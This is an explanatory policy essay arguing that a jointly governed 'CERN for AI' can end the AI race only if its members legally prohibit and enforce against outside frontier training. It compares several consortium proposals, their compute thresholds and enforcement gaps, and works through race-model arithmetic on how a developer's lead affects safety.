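# Why a CERN-style AI consortium still needs powers to prohibit outside development

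## What a joint AI project is, and the case that it needs a ban

A joint AI project is a programme to develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that several governments fund and govern together. Today, competing private companies build the most capable systems, mostly in the United States and China. Since about 2023, researchers, policy institutes and some of the companies themselves have suggested that states merge part or all of this work under a single international consortium. The idea is usually called "CERN for AI", after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

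Some backers of a joint AI project mainly want to share costs. Others hope that states which build AI together will stop racing to build it first, and will then have time to make it safe. Critics of this second hope argue that a jointly owned project ends the race only if the law forbids everyone else to train comparable systems. They add that such a ban would need the inspections and penalties that joint ownership seemed to make unnecessary.

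### Training, chips and FLOP

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose results depend on a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Computers set the weights through training, in which they repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its mistakes and adjust the weights slightly to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or other data. This stage lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which perform many calculations at once. A later stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses and takes less computation but a good deal of human labour. Frontier training means training the most capable general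 models of the day.

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public records of AI development, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. A run of that size requires many chips. If one good chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (a round figure, for illustration), it would need about 40,000 years to finish the run, and 100,000 of them working in parallel would need just under five months.

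According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 because developers use more chips, train for longer and buy better hardware. Training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation for a current frontier training run costs roughly $500 million, and they expect this to rise to $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

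A government can regulate frontier training by setting a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run is illegal or needs permission. The threshold is an imperfect proxy for the finished model's capability, because better algorithms have been reducing the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year.

### Why states might build AI together

The economic case for a joint project rests on the fact that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, although running it costs more as use grows. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) builds its proposal on this. It addresses mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", in a world where the United States has about 75 per cent of AI computing capacity and China has 15. It projects that by 2028 a leading training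 run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster of chips it runs on more than $20 billion, arguably too much for any one of these states to spend year after year. A state that stays out of frontier training can buy American or Chinese systems and depend on the seller, or hold back from using them and fall behind. The paper argues that several states can avoid both outcomes by pooling their chips, researchers and data.

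The safety case for a joint project is that it could relieve developers of the pressure to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes developers who each want, or say they want, to slow down and spend much more on safety, but cannot because the others would overtake them. In a single project, the same people could choose the pace and safety budget they thought right, and governments could add restrictions as needed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests that making frontier development safe and secure may take less effort in one institution than across many. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage compares the present situation to a world where each building is put up by one person, without enough time or expertise, because the law or mutual distrust keeps builders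 from working together.

According to a reply to the forum essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". Some are meant to provide a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, some to test other people's models, some to keep Europe supplied with computing power, and some to build frontier models jointly. Only the last group are joint AI projects in the sense used here.

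### What CERN may and may not do

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research group Forethought, points out that the models writers on joint AI projects use most often are CERN and the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. CERN's legal basis is a short treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which governments signed in Paris and which entered into force in September 1954.

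Article II of CERN's convention requires it to do research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", do no work for military requirements, and publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members pay for buildings, equipment and running costs according to their national incomes, and each has one vote in the governing council. When people propose a CERN for another field, most of them mean a machine too expensive for one country, with shared costs and open results.

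CERN's convention gives it no power to license, inspect or close an accelerator that belongs to somebody else. Article II confines it to building and running its own laboratories and organising cooperation in nuclear research. The one clause on overlap with other laboratories puts the duty on CERN, whose laboratories "shall seek to avoid duplicating" research already under way in member states. Members have no matching duty to leave high-energy physics to CERN. The bar on military work applies only to CERN itself, so it does not restrict members' own weapons laboratories, and members need not share information where they think sharing would harm their security.

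CERN has limited means of enforcing its rules. If a member fails to meet its obligations, the others can expel it by a two-thirds vote. Disputes between members that the council cannot settle go to the International Court of Justice, unless the parties choose another route. Once the convention had been in force for seven years, any member could leave by giving notice. These terms are enough for a physics laboratory, because a state that leaves and builds a rival accelerator does the remaining members no harm, and they might welcome the extra data.

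CERN decides who may use the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest accelerator, and no other laboratory has one like it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite this exclusive access as a parallel for the single AI facility they propose. But CERN controls access to the collider because it owns it. Owning a facility does not give a consortium the power to decide what other people may do with their own equipment on their own territory. That power has to come from law. If a group of states copied CERN's convention and replaced "accelerator" with "AI model", they would get a large shared data centre and a duty to make its results generally available, but every other developer would be as free as before.

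### Pooling projects and exclusive projects

Joint AI projects fall into two types. In a pooling project, states share money, chips and staff, and everyone else remains free to develop the same technology. The partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose is mainly a pooling project, since its purpose is to add a competitor at the frontier. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos proposes another in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* (2026), where he calls for Canada and the European Union to build publicly funded AI for academic research. He acknowledges that public AI "cannot prevent private companies from pursuing scientific results", but says it can give scientists an independent alternative.

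An exclusive project is one that its founders intend to be the only place where anyone develops AI above a set level. The plainest example is MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues describe as a single consortium that may train models above a compute threshold while its members outlaw such training everywhere else. Outside development is training above that level by anyone other than the consortium, including a rival government or a private company in a member state.

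A consortium has a legal monopoly if the law forbids others to compete, and a de facto monopoly if nobody else can or wants to keep up with it. CERN's position at the top of particle physics is de facto. One of the main points in dispute is whether an AI consortium could also lead its field without a legal ban on competitors.

### The argument

Suppose eleven states can each afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten of them replace their national programmes with a joint one that can afford a run of 10²⁷. The eleventh stays out. Its runs grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for the industry, so it will reach 10²⁷ in about 17 months. The ten merged partly to gain time, and they plan to test their first big model for a full year before training a larger one. If they do, the eleventh state will be five months from matching that model when the year ends. Meanwhile, a company in one of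 the ten states, impatient with the consortium's caution, buys chips and starts a large run of its own.

The ten states can drop the year of testing and stay ahead by moving faster. They can offer the eleventh state and the company good terms to join, which either may refuse. Or they can forbid both efforts. A statute might bind the company, but the eleventh state would have to sign a treaty or give way to pressure. In both cases, someone has to detect a suspected run, decide whether it broke the ban, and impose a penalty if it did. The states would have needed the same arrangements if all eleven had kept their own programmes and only agreed to cap the size of their training runs.

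The general argument has five premises, though the third is strictly a conclusion from the first two:

1. The safety benefit of a joint AI project comes from having no close rival.
2. The project's size and its attractiveness to members do not secure that position.
3. So the states behind the project must forbid outside development.
4. A prohibition needs detection, rulings and sanctions.
5. These are the powers that states hoped to do without when they chose to build AI jointly.

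A project that pools resources can save its members money, or free them from dependence on foreign suppliers, however many rivals it has. The first premise applies only to projects whose supporters promise an end to the race, and some of those supporters accept it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that does essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It argues that most of the gains from an international project to build AGI come from a monopoly on developing it, whether in fact or in law, and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

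The second premise is a prediction, and a defender of voluntary schemes would dispute it. A consortium with most of the world's chips might have such a long lead over its best outside rival that no ban is necessary. Or its terms for joining might be so generous that nobody left outside wants to compete. The argument for a ban holds only if neither outcome can be relied on.

The third premise is easy to overlook because a proposal can assume a ban without discussing it at length. Finke describes what a unified project would allow its members to do, then assumes in a single sentence that everyone outside the project would remain under the original restrictions. In that scenario, the limits on training come first and the joint project is a possible reason to relax them, so the ban is already in place when the project starts. A project founded without an agreement on such limits would have to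 create one.

Texts disagree about the fifth premise. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggest two ways to coordinate the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable even than AGI. Major governments could set up a project that many current efforts become part of, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Because these are presented as alternatives, the joint project looks like a substitute for a rule. They also warn that stopping superintelligence altogether would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which helps explain the appeal of a substitute. But they also call for an international authority that could inspect any effort above a certain threshold, so they were hardly trying to avoid enforcement.

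Other designers never claimed that their projects could do without a ban. Hausenloy and colleagues propose in their abstract a moratorium on outside development to make their consortium the only one. In Forethought's plan, member states agree from the start to ban frontier training outside the project, and non-members that refuse to stop such training lose access to AI-related trade. The fifth premise therefore doesn't show that proposals like these are inconsistent. The first four premises do not depend on the fifth. If the first four hold, an exclusive project needs powers to detect violations, rule on them and impose sanctions, whether or not its founders said so at the outset.

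## What the main proposals say about development outside the project

Proposals for joint AI projects differ most in what they would let everybody else do. Some would let a rival government or company keep training any model it liked, while others would require a permit, stop it from buying the chips, or make the training illegal. Even when a proposal's whole design depends on outsiders holding back, it seldom devotes more than a page or two to the subject.

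### Projects that leave outsiders free

Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership of mid-sized economies to reach the frontier alongside the United States and China. They write that it "need not dominate the frontier to exert meaningful influence", and they propose no compute threshold and no ban. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and receive licensing rights in proportion. Some states might join as founders and others only as research partners. Companies in member states could keep training their own models, although Abecassis and colleagues hope that cheap access to a shared model will let these companies concentrate on post-training and applications. The founders would decide who gets the finished models. If they chose to publish the weights, anyone could download them and train them further.

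The partnership might still influence outside developers. A reputation for responsible work could draw scarce researchers away from American firms and push those firms to raise their standards. Having a frontier model would also give members more influence in negotiations over international rules, though Abecassis and colleagues leave open what those rules should be. But the partnership would be badly placed to order American firms to stop development, because the plan assumes that members can keep buying advanced chips, many of them from American companies.

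European calls for a "CERN for AI" have similar aims. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations argues that a shared European facility would give the continent enough computing power to build its own frontier models, support new companies and depend less on foreign suppliers. The think tank's later blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, links the idea to a call by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and describes the goal as trustworthy AI. Europe could achieve all of this without any change in what American and Chinese laboratories do.

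Some European governments have begun to act on the idea. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*, reported that France, Germany and the Commission were behind a European Frontier AI initiative, which they planned to launch in late March. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* describes a planned non-profit laboratory whose early priorities include agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. EuroHPC JU (2026), the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, offered one team up to 2.5 per cent of its computing capacity for a year to train a frontier model. Each scheme would add a developer at the frontier without removing any existing ones.

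*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates building AI from policing it. Two of the four institutions it describes are joint projects. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and make them available to countries that the market serves badly. An AI Safety Project, modelled on CERN, would bring researchers together to make AI reliable and hard to misuse. Neither would have exclusive rights to develop advanced AI, and the Safety Project could hardly function without outside development, since it would borrow its models from the leading developers.

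A separate Advanced AI Governance Organization would handle rules, inspections and any control over chips. Ho and colleagues suggest linking this organization to the Collaborative through membership. States that accept stricter regulation, or limits on military AI, could receive the Collaborative's technology as a reward, or the Collaborative could admit only states that had accepted the rules. A state that refused would lose access to the technology, and perhaps some export markets, but it could continue training AI models.

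Ho and colleagues include a table that matches institutional functions to goals. For managing geopolitical risk, they mark monitoring and control of inputs "yes" but joint development of frontier AI only "maybe". So they take the idea of a shared project seriously, but do not expect it to replace a rule backed by compliance checks.

### Exclusivity through the sale of chips

A consortium could also try to keep hardware from outsiders, without forbidding them to train. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and large technology companies. The allies might include Britain, several European NATO members, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States leads. The United States would probably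 make the final decisions after informing or consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they disliked the result. Belfield would exclude China, judging the risk of espionage too high.

The partnership would begin by ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one frontier model. If the pilot went well, it would buy each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years, and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Belfield says that the plan "would not be 'banning' private developers". When the partnership moved on to newer chips, licensed organisations in member states could have the old ones. A company that stayed outside could train smaller models or build on the partnership's.

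Belfield does not explain in detail what would make a chip maker turn away its other customers. A contract might do it if the partnership paid enough to replace the lost sales. If governments had to order the company to sell only to the partnership, the law would still be restricting outside development, by limiting the supply of chips. China would face a legal restriction in either case, because the partnership would "continue and deepen" the existing export controls.

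Belfield also proposes three regulatory schemes alongside the partnership. National authorities would examine training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and might later require their approval in advance. An international agency would check the national authorities. A chip treaty would bar states without certified regulation from importing the most advanced chips. The partnership could do without its own ban partly because other institutions would already regulate large training runs and access to advanced chips.

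A consortium could take the same approach further by holding most of the world's advanced chips itself, at a few sites, and letting states use them for approved purposes. Its ownership of the chips would then prevent much of the development that a prohibition would forbid, because a state without chips cannot train models. Somebody would still have to stop states from withholding chips they already had or secretly making new ones. And as better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given capability, the consortium would have to control smaller and smaller stocks of hardware too.

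### MAGIC and the compute cap

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a consortium, MAGIC, that would have no legal rivals, and suggest limiting other people's training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. At an illustrative rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about a month. In 2026, such a rule would forbid companies to train the next generation of models, or anything close to the size of the models they already sell. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit as algorithms improve.

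Any state could join MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine powerful countries such as the United States and China championing it, with broad participation in the moratorium and a much smaller, vetted group doing the research. They set no voting rules, but they do sketch a route to the ban. The United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development would first impose national moratoriums, and a treaty would then build on these. As in Finke's scenario, at least part of the ban would be in place before the joint project existed.

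To enforce the limit, member governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out processing power, to block any run above it. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new monitoring inside a country, because the companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Members would then verify one another's enforcement, which Hausenloy and colleagues compare in a footnote to proposals for an international agency that inspects hardware and may need to enter data centres. In the longer term, members would keep a directory of chips. They would also refuse to export chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that had not signed or had not complied.

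Relying on cloud companies leaves gaps. If a developer splits a run of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP evenly among three providers, each sees a job of 8 × 10²³, which is under the limit, and Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who should add the three together. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, would be policing itself. The proposal also includes no penalty for a company that breaks the rule. The abstract states that the paper does not address the "legislative strategies and rules needed to enforce a ban", or whether a moratorium is politically feasible.

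*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) adds detail to part of the scheme. Miotti, who also co-wrote the MAGIC paper, first prepared these recommendations for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. They set two compute thresholds for training. Only MAGIC may train models above the "moratorium threshold", again 10²⁴ FLOP. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", for which Miotti gives no figure, a company may train a model if it convinces a MAGIC-certified regulator that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low. Training below the danger threshold is unrestricted. MAGIC would set and revise both thresholds.

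Hausenloy and colleagues had already suggested, in a footnote, that governments should supervise runs below the prohibited size. Miotti's version requires developers to show that a system is safe before building it, but Miotti concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they learn, a strict regulator would have to refuse every application, so companies could not carry out even the training runs that the proposal would allow with permission.

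Miotti is more definite than the earlier paper about who would enforce the rules. MAGIC itself would enforce the cap and prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. Governments would keep a register of large runs and employ a small team to watch for danger, with emergency powers to halt a run. States that stayed out of the treaty could face export controls and sanctions. It remains unclear how MAGIC would act inside a member state whose government objected, for example if the run was the government's own. Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit. In 2026, Finke still described work on an international agreement as in its very early stages.

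A compute cap can also be proposed on its own. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty whose main provision is a ban on training above an agreed amount of computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would likewise prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP, according to the institute's *Summary*.

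### Forethought's permit system

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four make products essential to the chip industry. Other countries could join later by buying equity and accepting the rules. Forethought wants to encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

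Voting rights would depend on equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that verifiably refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could also buy equity but not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Forethought gives two different rules for major decisions. The summary requires two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need at least five of the other eight to agree. The draft treaty mentions only two-thirds of the votes. Under that rule, if companies bought all of the last 23 per cent and those shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of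 the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to take major decisions alone.

The plan also contains more than one version of the rule on outside development. In the summary, members "agree to ban all frontier training runs outside of the project". In a longer explanation, they agree to stop training frontier models "for AI R&D" (research and development on AI itself). The draft treaty is milder still and lets a member train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP if the consortium approves the run and the member accepts oversight to verify that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research.

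This last version is a licensing system. Under a flat ban, a run's legality depends only on its size, so any outside run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP is illegal. Under the draft treaty, a company could train a model of that size to design medicines if it had a permit and the overseers were satisfied that the model could not do much AI research.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) observes that proposals for an international project generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. One note in the series argues for restricting only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research, while encouraging useful ones such as forecasting. AI research is the obvious capability to single out because a model that is good at it can help its owner build successively better models. An outsider with such a model might catch up quickly from far behind. Letting other work continue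 could weaken the incentive to race and make industry more willing to cooperate.

The note says it is unclear whether the separation is technically possible, and there is good reason to doubt it. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and working out why they failed, and customers pay for models that can do the same things in other fields. Overseers would therefore have to examine the training data and test the model's abilities, possibly several times during training. To enforce a flat ban, they would only need to know roughly how much computation a developer had used.

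A permit system also puts the consortium in charge of approving its own competitors' runs. Forethought's list of major decisions doesn't include approving an outside run or changing the threshold. As the list stands, a simple majority would settle both, so the US government could license a run by an American company and refuse one by a German company without anyone else's vote. The plan is meant to limit American power over the most important questions, and whether to allow an outside run may be one of them. The omission may be an oversight, since Forethought describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

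Forethought's proposed limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's and about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. It would not affect existing models, but it would begin to restrict new ones within a generation if the compute used in frontier training runs keeps doubling in just over five months, as it has recently. The consortium could adjust the limit.

Non-members could also apply for permission to exceed the limit. The draft treaty offers them benefits for staying in good standing, but it lists the right to buy frontier chips only as a benefit of membership. A non-member could therefore comply with every rule and still find it hard to build a model large enough to need a permit.

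### How much enforcement the designs include

The table compares the designs in which the rules for outsiders are clear enough to set side by side.

| Proposal | Members | Exclusive? | Threshold | Who is bound | Enforcement specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized economies | No | None | Nobody | None |
| Ho and colleagues (Frontier AI Collaborative) | A broad coalition, with private partners | No | None | Only states that accept separate rules | Left to a separate organisation |
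| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | In effect, if chip makers sell only to the project | No ban; extra scrutiny from about 10²⁶ FLOP | Chip sellers and, through them, buyers | Priority or exclusive chip sales; export controls |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs | Yes | 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers in member states; others through chip controls | Cloud companies block runs; members verify one another; export controls |
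| Miotti | Any state that signs | Yes, above the higher limit | 10²⁴ FLOP, and a lower limit without a figure | As above | Registers, certified regulators, emergency shutdown, export controls, sanctions |
| Forethought | Nine founders, then others; the US has 52% of equity | Yes in the summary; by permit in the draft treaty | 10²⁷ FLOP | Members by treaty; others through trade | Oversight of approved runs; exclusion from AI trade |

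Proposals for exclusive projects usually state the exclusivity in a sentence and leave most of its enforcement for later. Miotti goes furthest, with registers and regulators, but much is still missing. For example, nobody has clear authority to inspect the building if a government denies that a training run took place. Forethought includes enforcement in its list of major decisions, which establishes how members would vote on a violation but not what they could do about it.

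The proposals cover the rules for outsiders in less detail than other parts of the design, although these rules are what would make either project the only one of its kind. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss biometric locks and the merits of Singapore as a site, and Forethought specifies equity shares to the percentage point. Both papers are short, and an outline of an institution need not set out detailed offences and penalties.

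Finke is unusually explicit about what would happen if strong enforcement were never established. The training limits in Finke's scenario bind the NATO countries and China. If these signatories cannot shut down one another's computers, their main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to their reputations. Finke also assesses the joint project as a condition for relaxing the limits. Finke rates this condition high on verifiability, because states could easily tell whether the project existed, but low on respect for sovereignty and on precedent. If the agreement names a particular state as an essential partner, that state could also keep the limits in force for everyone by refusing to join.

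The penalties that the exclusive designs do specify work mainly by cutting off trade, especially in chips. They are useful against a state that has to import its hardware, but much weaker against one that makes its own or has already bought enough, and they do nothing about a member that controls part of the supply. How well the penalties work therefore depends partly on who the members are. Belfield includes Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the most advanced chips, and excludes China, which then becomes the chief outsider to hold back. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of bringing China in. If China declined, the founders would still have to hold it back, and would need Taiwan's cooperation to keep chips from it.

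## Why the safety benefits depend on having no close rival

Designers of exclusive projects accept the trouble of holding outsiders back because they expect a monopoly to make AI safer. According to Forethought, even a short monopoly on AGI would let the developer slow down during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes very fast. Forethought thinks that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The developer could also concentrate on applications with less commercial or military value, ban particularly dangerous ones, and secure its model weights more easily. With more time, it could choose safer but slower methods, such as training a model in small steps and testing it thoroughly after each one.

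A close rival makes pauses and slow methods much less useful. If a consortium with a two-month lead pauses for six months, a rival will have the most capable system by the end of the pause, and the consortium will have applied its precautions to a less capable one.

A close rival also weakens the consortium's control over dangerous uses. The consortium can refuse to let its model help design a pathogen, but if a rival two months behind sells a similar model without that restriction, the refusal delays the danger by only two months. Military uses are even harder to give up, because a government that expects an enemy to have AI weapons next year will want its own. Forethought suggests that a larger lead would ease this pressure.

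Of the safety benefits, protecting the weights depends least on having no close rival. Isolated networks and staff vetting work equally well with or without one. A monopoly still helps, because fewer organisations hold weights worth stealing and the developer can accept security measures that slow its own staff. But a joint project also brings in more countries, which Forethought says could make information security harder. It proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and dividing them among the founding members, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock them.

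### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the consortium is nine months ahead of its best outside rival, which keeps working at a steady pace. A three-month pause cuts the lead to six months, and a twelve-month pause puts the rival three months ahead. If the consortium works at half speed, it loses half a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up after 18 months.

At half speed, a nine-month lead lasts 18 months. The consortium makes nine months' worth of progress in that time, so it gains nine extra months for safety work. It would gain the same amount by stopping completely for nine months, or by working at three-quarter speed, which would make the lead last three years. In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − p) months at a fraction p of full speed, but the extra time is always L. A consortium can spread the delay out or take it all at once, perhaps when its models start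 to do something alarming, but it will fall behind if the total delay exceeds its lead.

Present leads would not allow much delay. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If all the leading American companies merged, their closest rivals would be Chinese, so the merged project could delay for 6 to 12 months, compared with a few months for a single company now.

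Amodei argued in an earlier essay that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

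The calculation assumes that the two sides are equally fast when both try their hardest. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is that it has about nine times as much computing power. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. A developer with that advantage could work at half speed and still make 95 per cent of its rival's progress, so a nine-month lead would last 15 years.

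But at full speed, the same developer would extend its lead by almost 11 months every year, and Amodei's figures show nothing close to that. The advantage may be recent, since computing power matters more as AI does more of the research. Or Chinese developers may have been making up the difference by copying.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can get ahead by neglecting safety. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting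 precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can benefit by changing only its own choice.

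Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity *e*, the leader can choose complete safety.

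The chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) as long as µ is no greater than *e*. If µ and *e* are both 1 and the eleven states from the earlier example each run a separate team, the chance is 92 per cent. If ten of them merge, and the merged team is as capable as its best member was, the chance falls to about 58 per cent. If the eleventh joins as well, the single team has nobody to race against and chooses complete safety, so the chance is zero. The last state's entry therefore removes 58 percentage points of risk, compared with 34 for the merger of the other ten. These percentages depend on the chosen inputs and are not forecasts, but they show how much danger a single outsider can add.

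Which teams merge also matters. The next table covers five teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an enmity of 1. In it, a merged team is as capable as its best member, except in the fourth row, where pooling raises its capability from 0.8 to 0.85.

| Who merges | Leader | Best rival | Gap | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Everyone except the second team | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90% |
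| The first and second teams | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Everyone except the first team | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Everybody | 0.9 | None | – | 0% |

A merger that leaves out the strongest rival brings no safety benefit here unless pooling makes the merged team more capable. The fourth row resembles the partnership of mid-sized economies that Abecassis and colleagues propose. If that partnership reached the frontier, the American and Chinese leaders would have one more close competitor, and in the race model they would respond by cutting their precautions.

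Armstrong and colleagues generally favour merging teams, but an exception can arise when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the big risks, because strong ones expect to win anyway, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ, the importance of skill, equal to 4, their formula gives a 4.7 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five. Adding teams helps only when skill matters a great deal, and in those cases the risk is already low.

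The first premise may also need to change, because in the race model the leader's safety depends on the gap divided by the enmity, so a small gap is enough when enmity is small. With an enmity of 0.1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can choose complete safety. A close rival is dangerous when the consortium's members would hate to see it win. Canada would probably worry less about a British laboratory two months behind than about a Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or agreeing on common aims, none of which requires a monopoly.

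The zero in the last row of the table is too low. It would be right only if complete safety were possible and a team without rivals had no other reason to hurry. But the consortium might not know how to make its system safe, and governments that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars would want results before the next election. A monopoly removes one reason to take risks but creates other problems, such as concentrated power.

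### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 a leading developer slowed down while its rivals were free to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down, but rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The essay follows one from September that called for a slowdown, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

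According to the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei says no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Four months earlier, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic's decision shows that the pressure leaves some room for restraint, but outsiders can't easily tell how much restraint the company exercised. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pre-training one set of models and moved on to post-training, as it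 would have done anyway.

Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimate is the difference the delay makes to dates forecast by the group's computer model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the model as predicting when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding and, later, superintelligence.

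The six-week wait amounts to a delay of only a few days because Anthropic's research continues. While the big training run is on hold, staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments with the help of existing models, and the run can use what they learn when it starts in January. For the same reason, Anthropic probably loses much less than six weeks of its technical lead, although its next product may reach customers six weeks late.

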